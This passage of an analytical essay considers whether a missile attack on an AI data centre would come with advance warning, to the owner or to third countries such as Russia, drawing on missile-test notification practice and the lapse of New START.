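An attacker would probably give a data centre's owner a few minutes' notice or none, because a day's warning would let the owner evacuate the staff, copy the model's weights and prepare air defences. Advance notice works well for missile tests because neither side wants a test to cause alarm. China has an agreement with Russia to announce launches, and it notified several countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

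Warning other countries is more realistic. A missile flying from China to the American Midwest would pass over Russia, whose conditions for nuclear use include data showing incoming ballistic missiles. China would have a strong reason to tell Moscow where the missile was going, as the United States did with Pakistan in 1998. The warning would still have to reach the radar crews in time, and Norway's did not. Routine contact makes this easier, but the United States and Russia now have less of it. New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, lapsed in February 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*.
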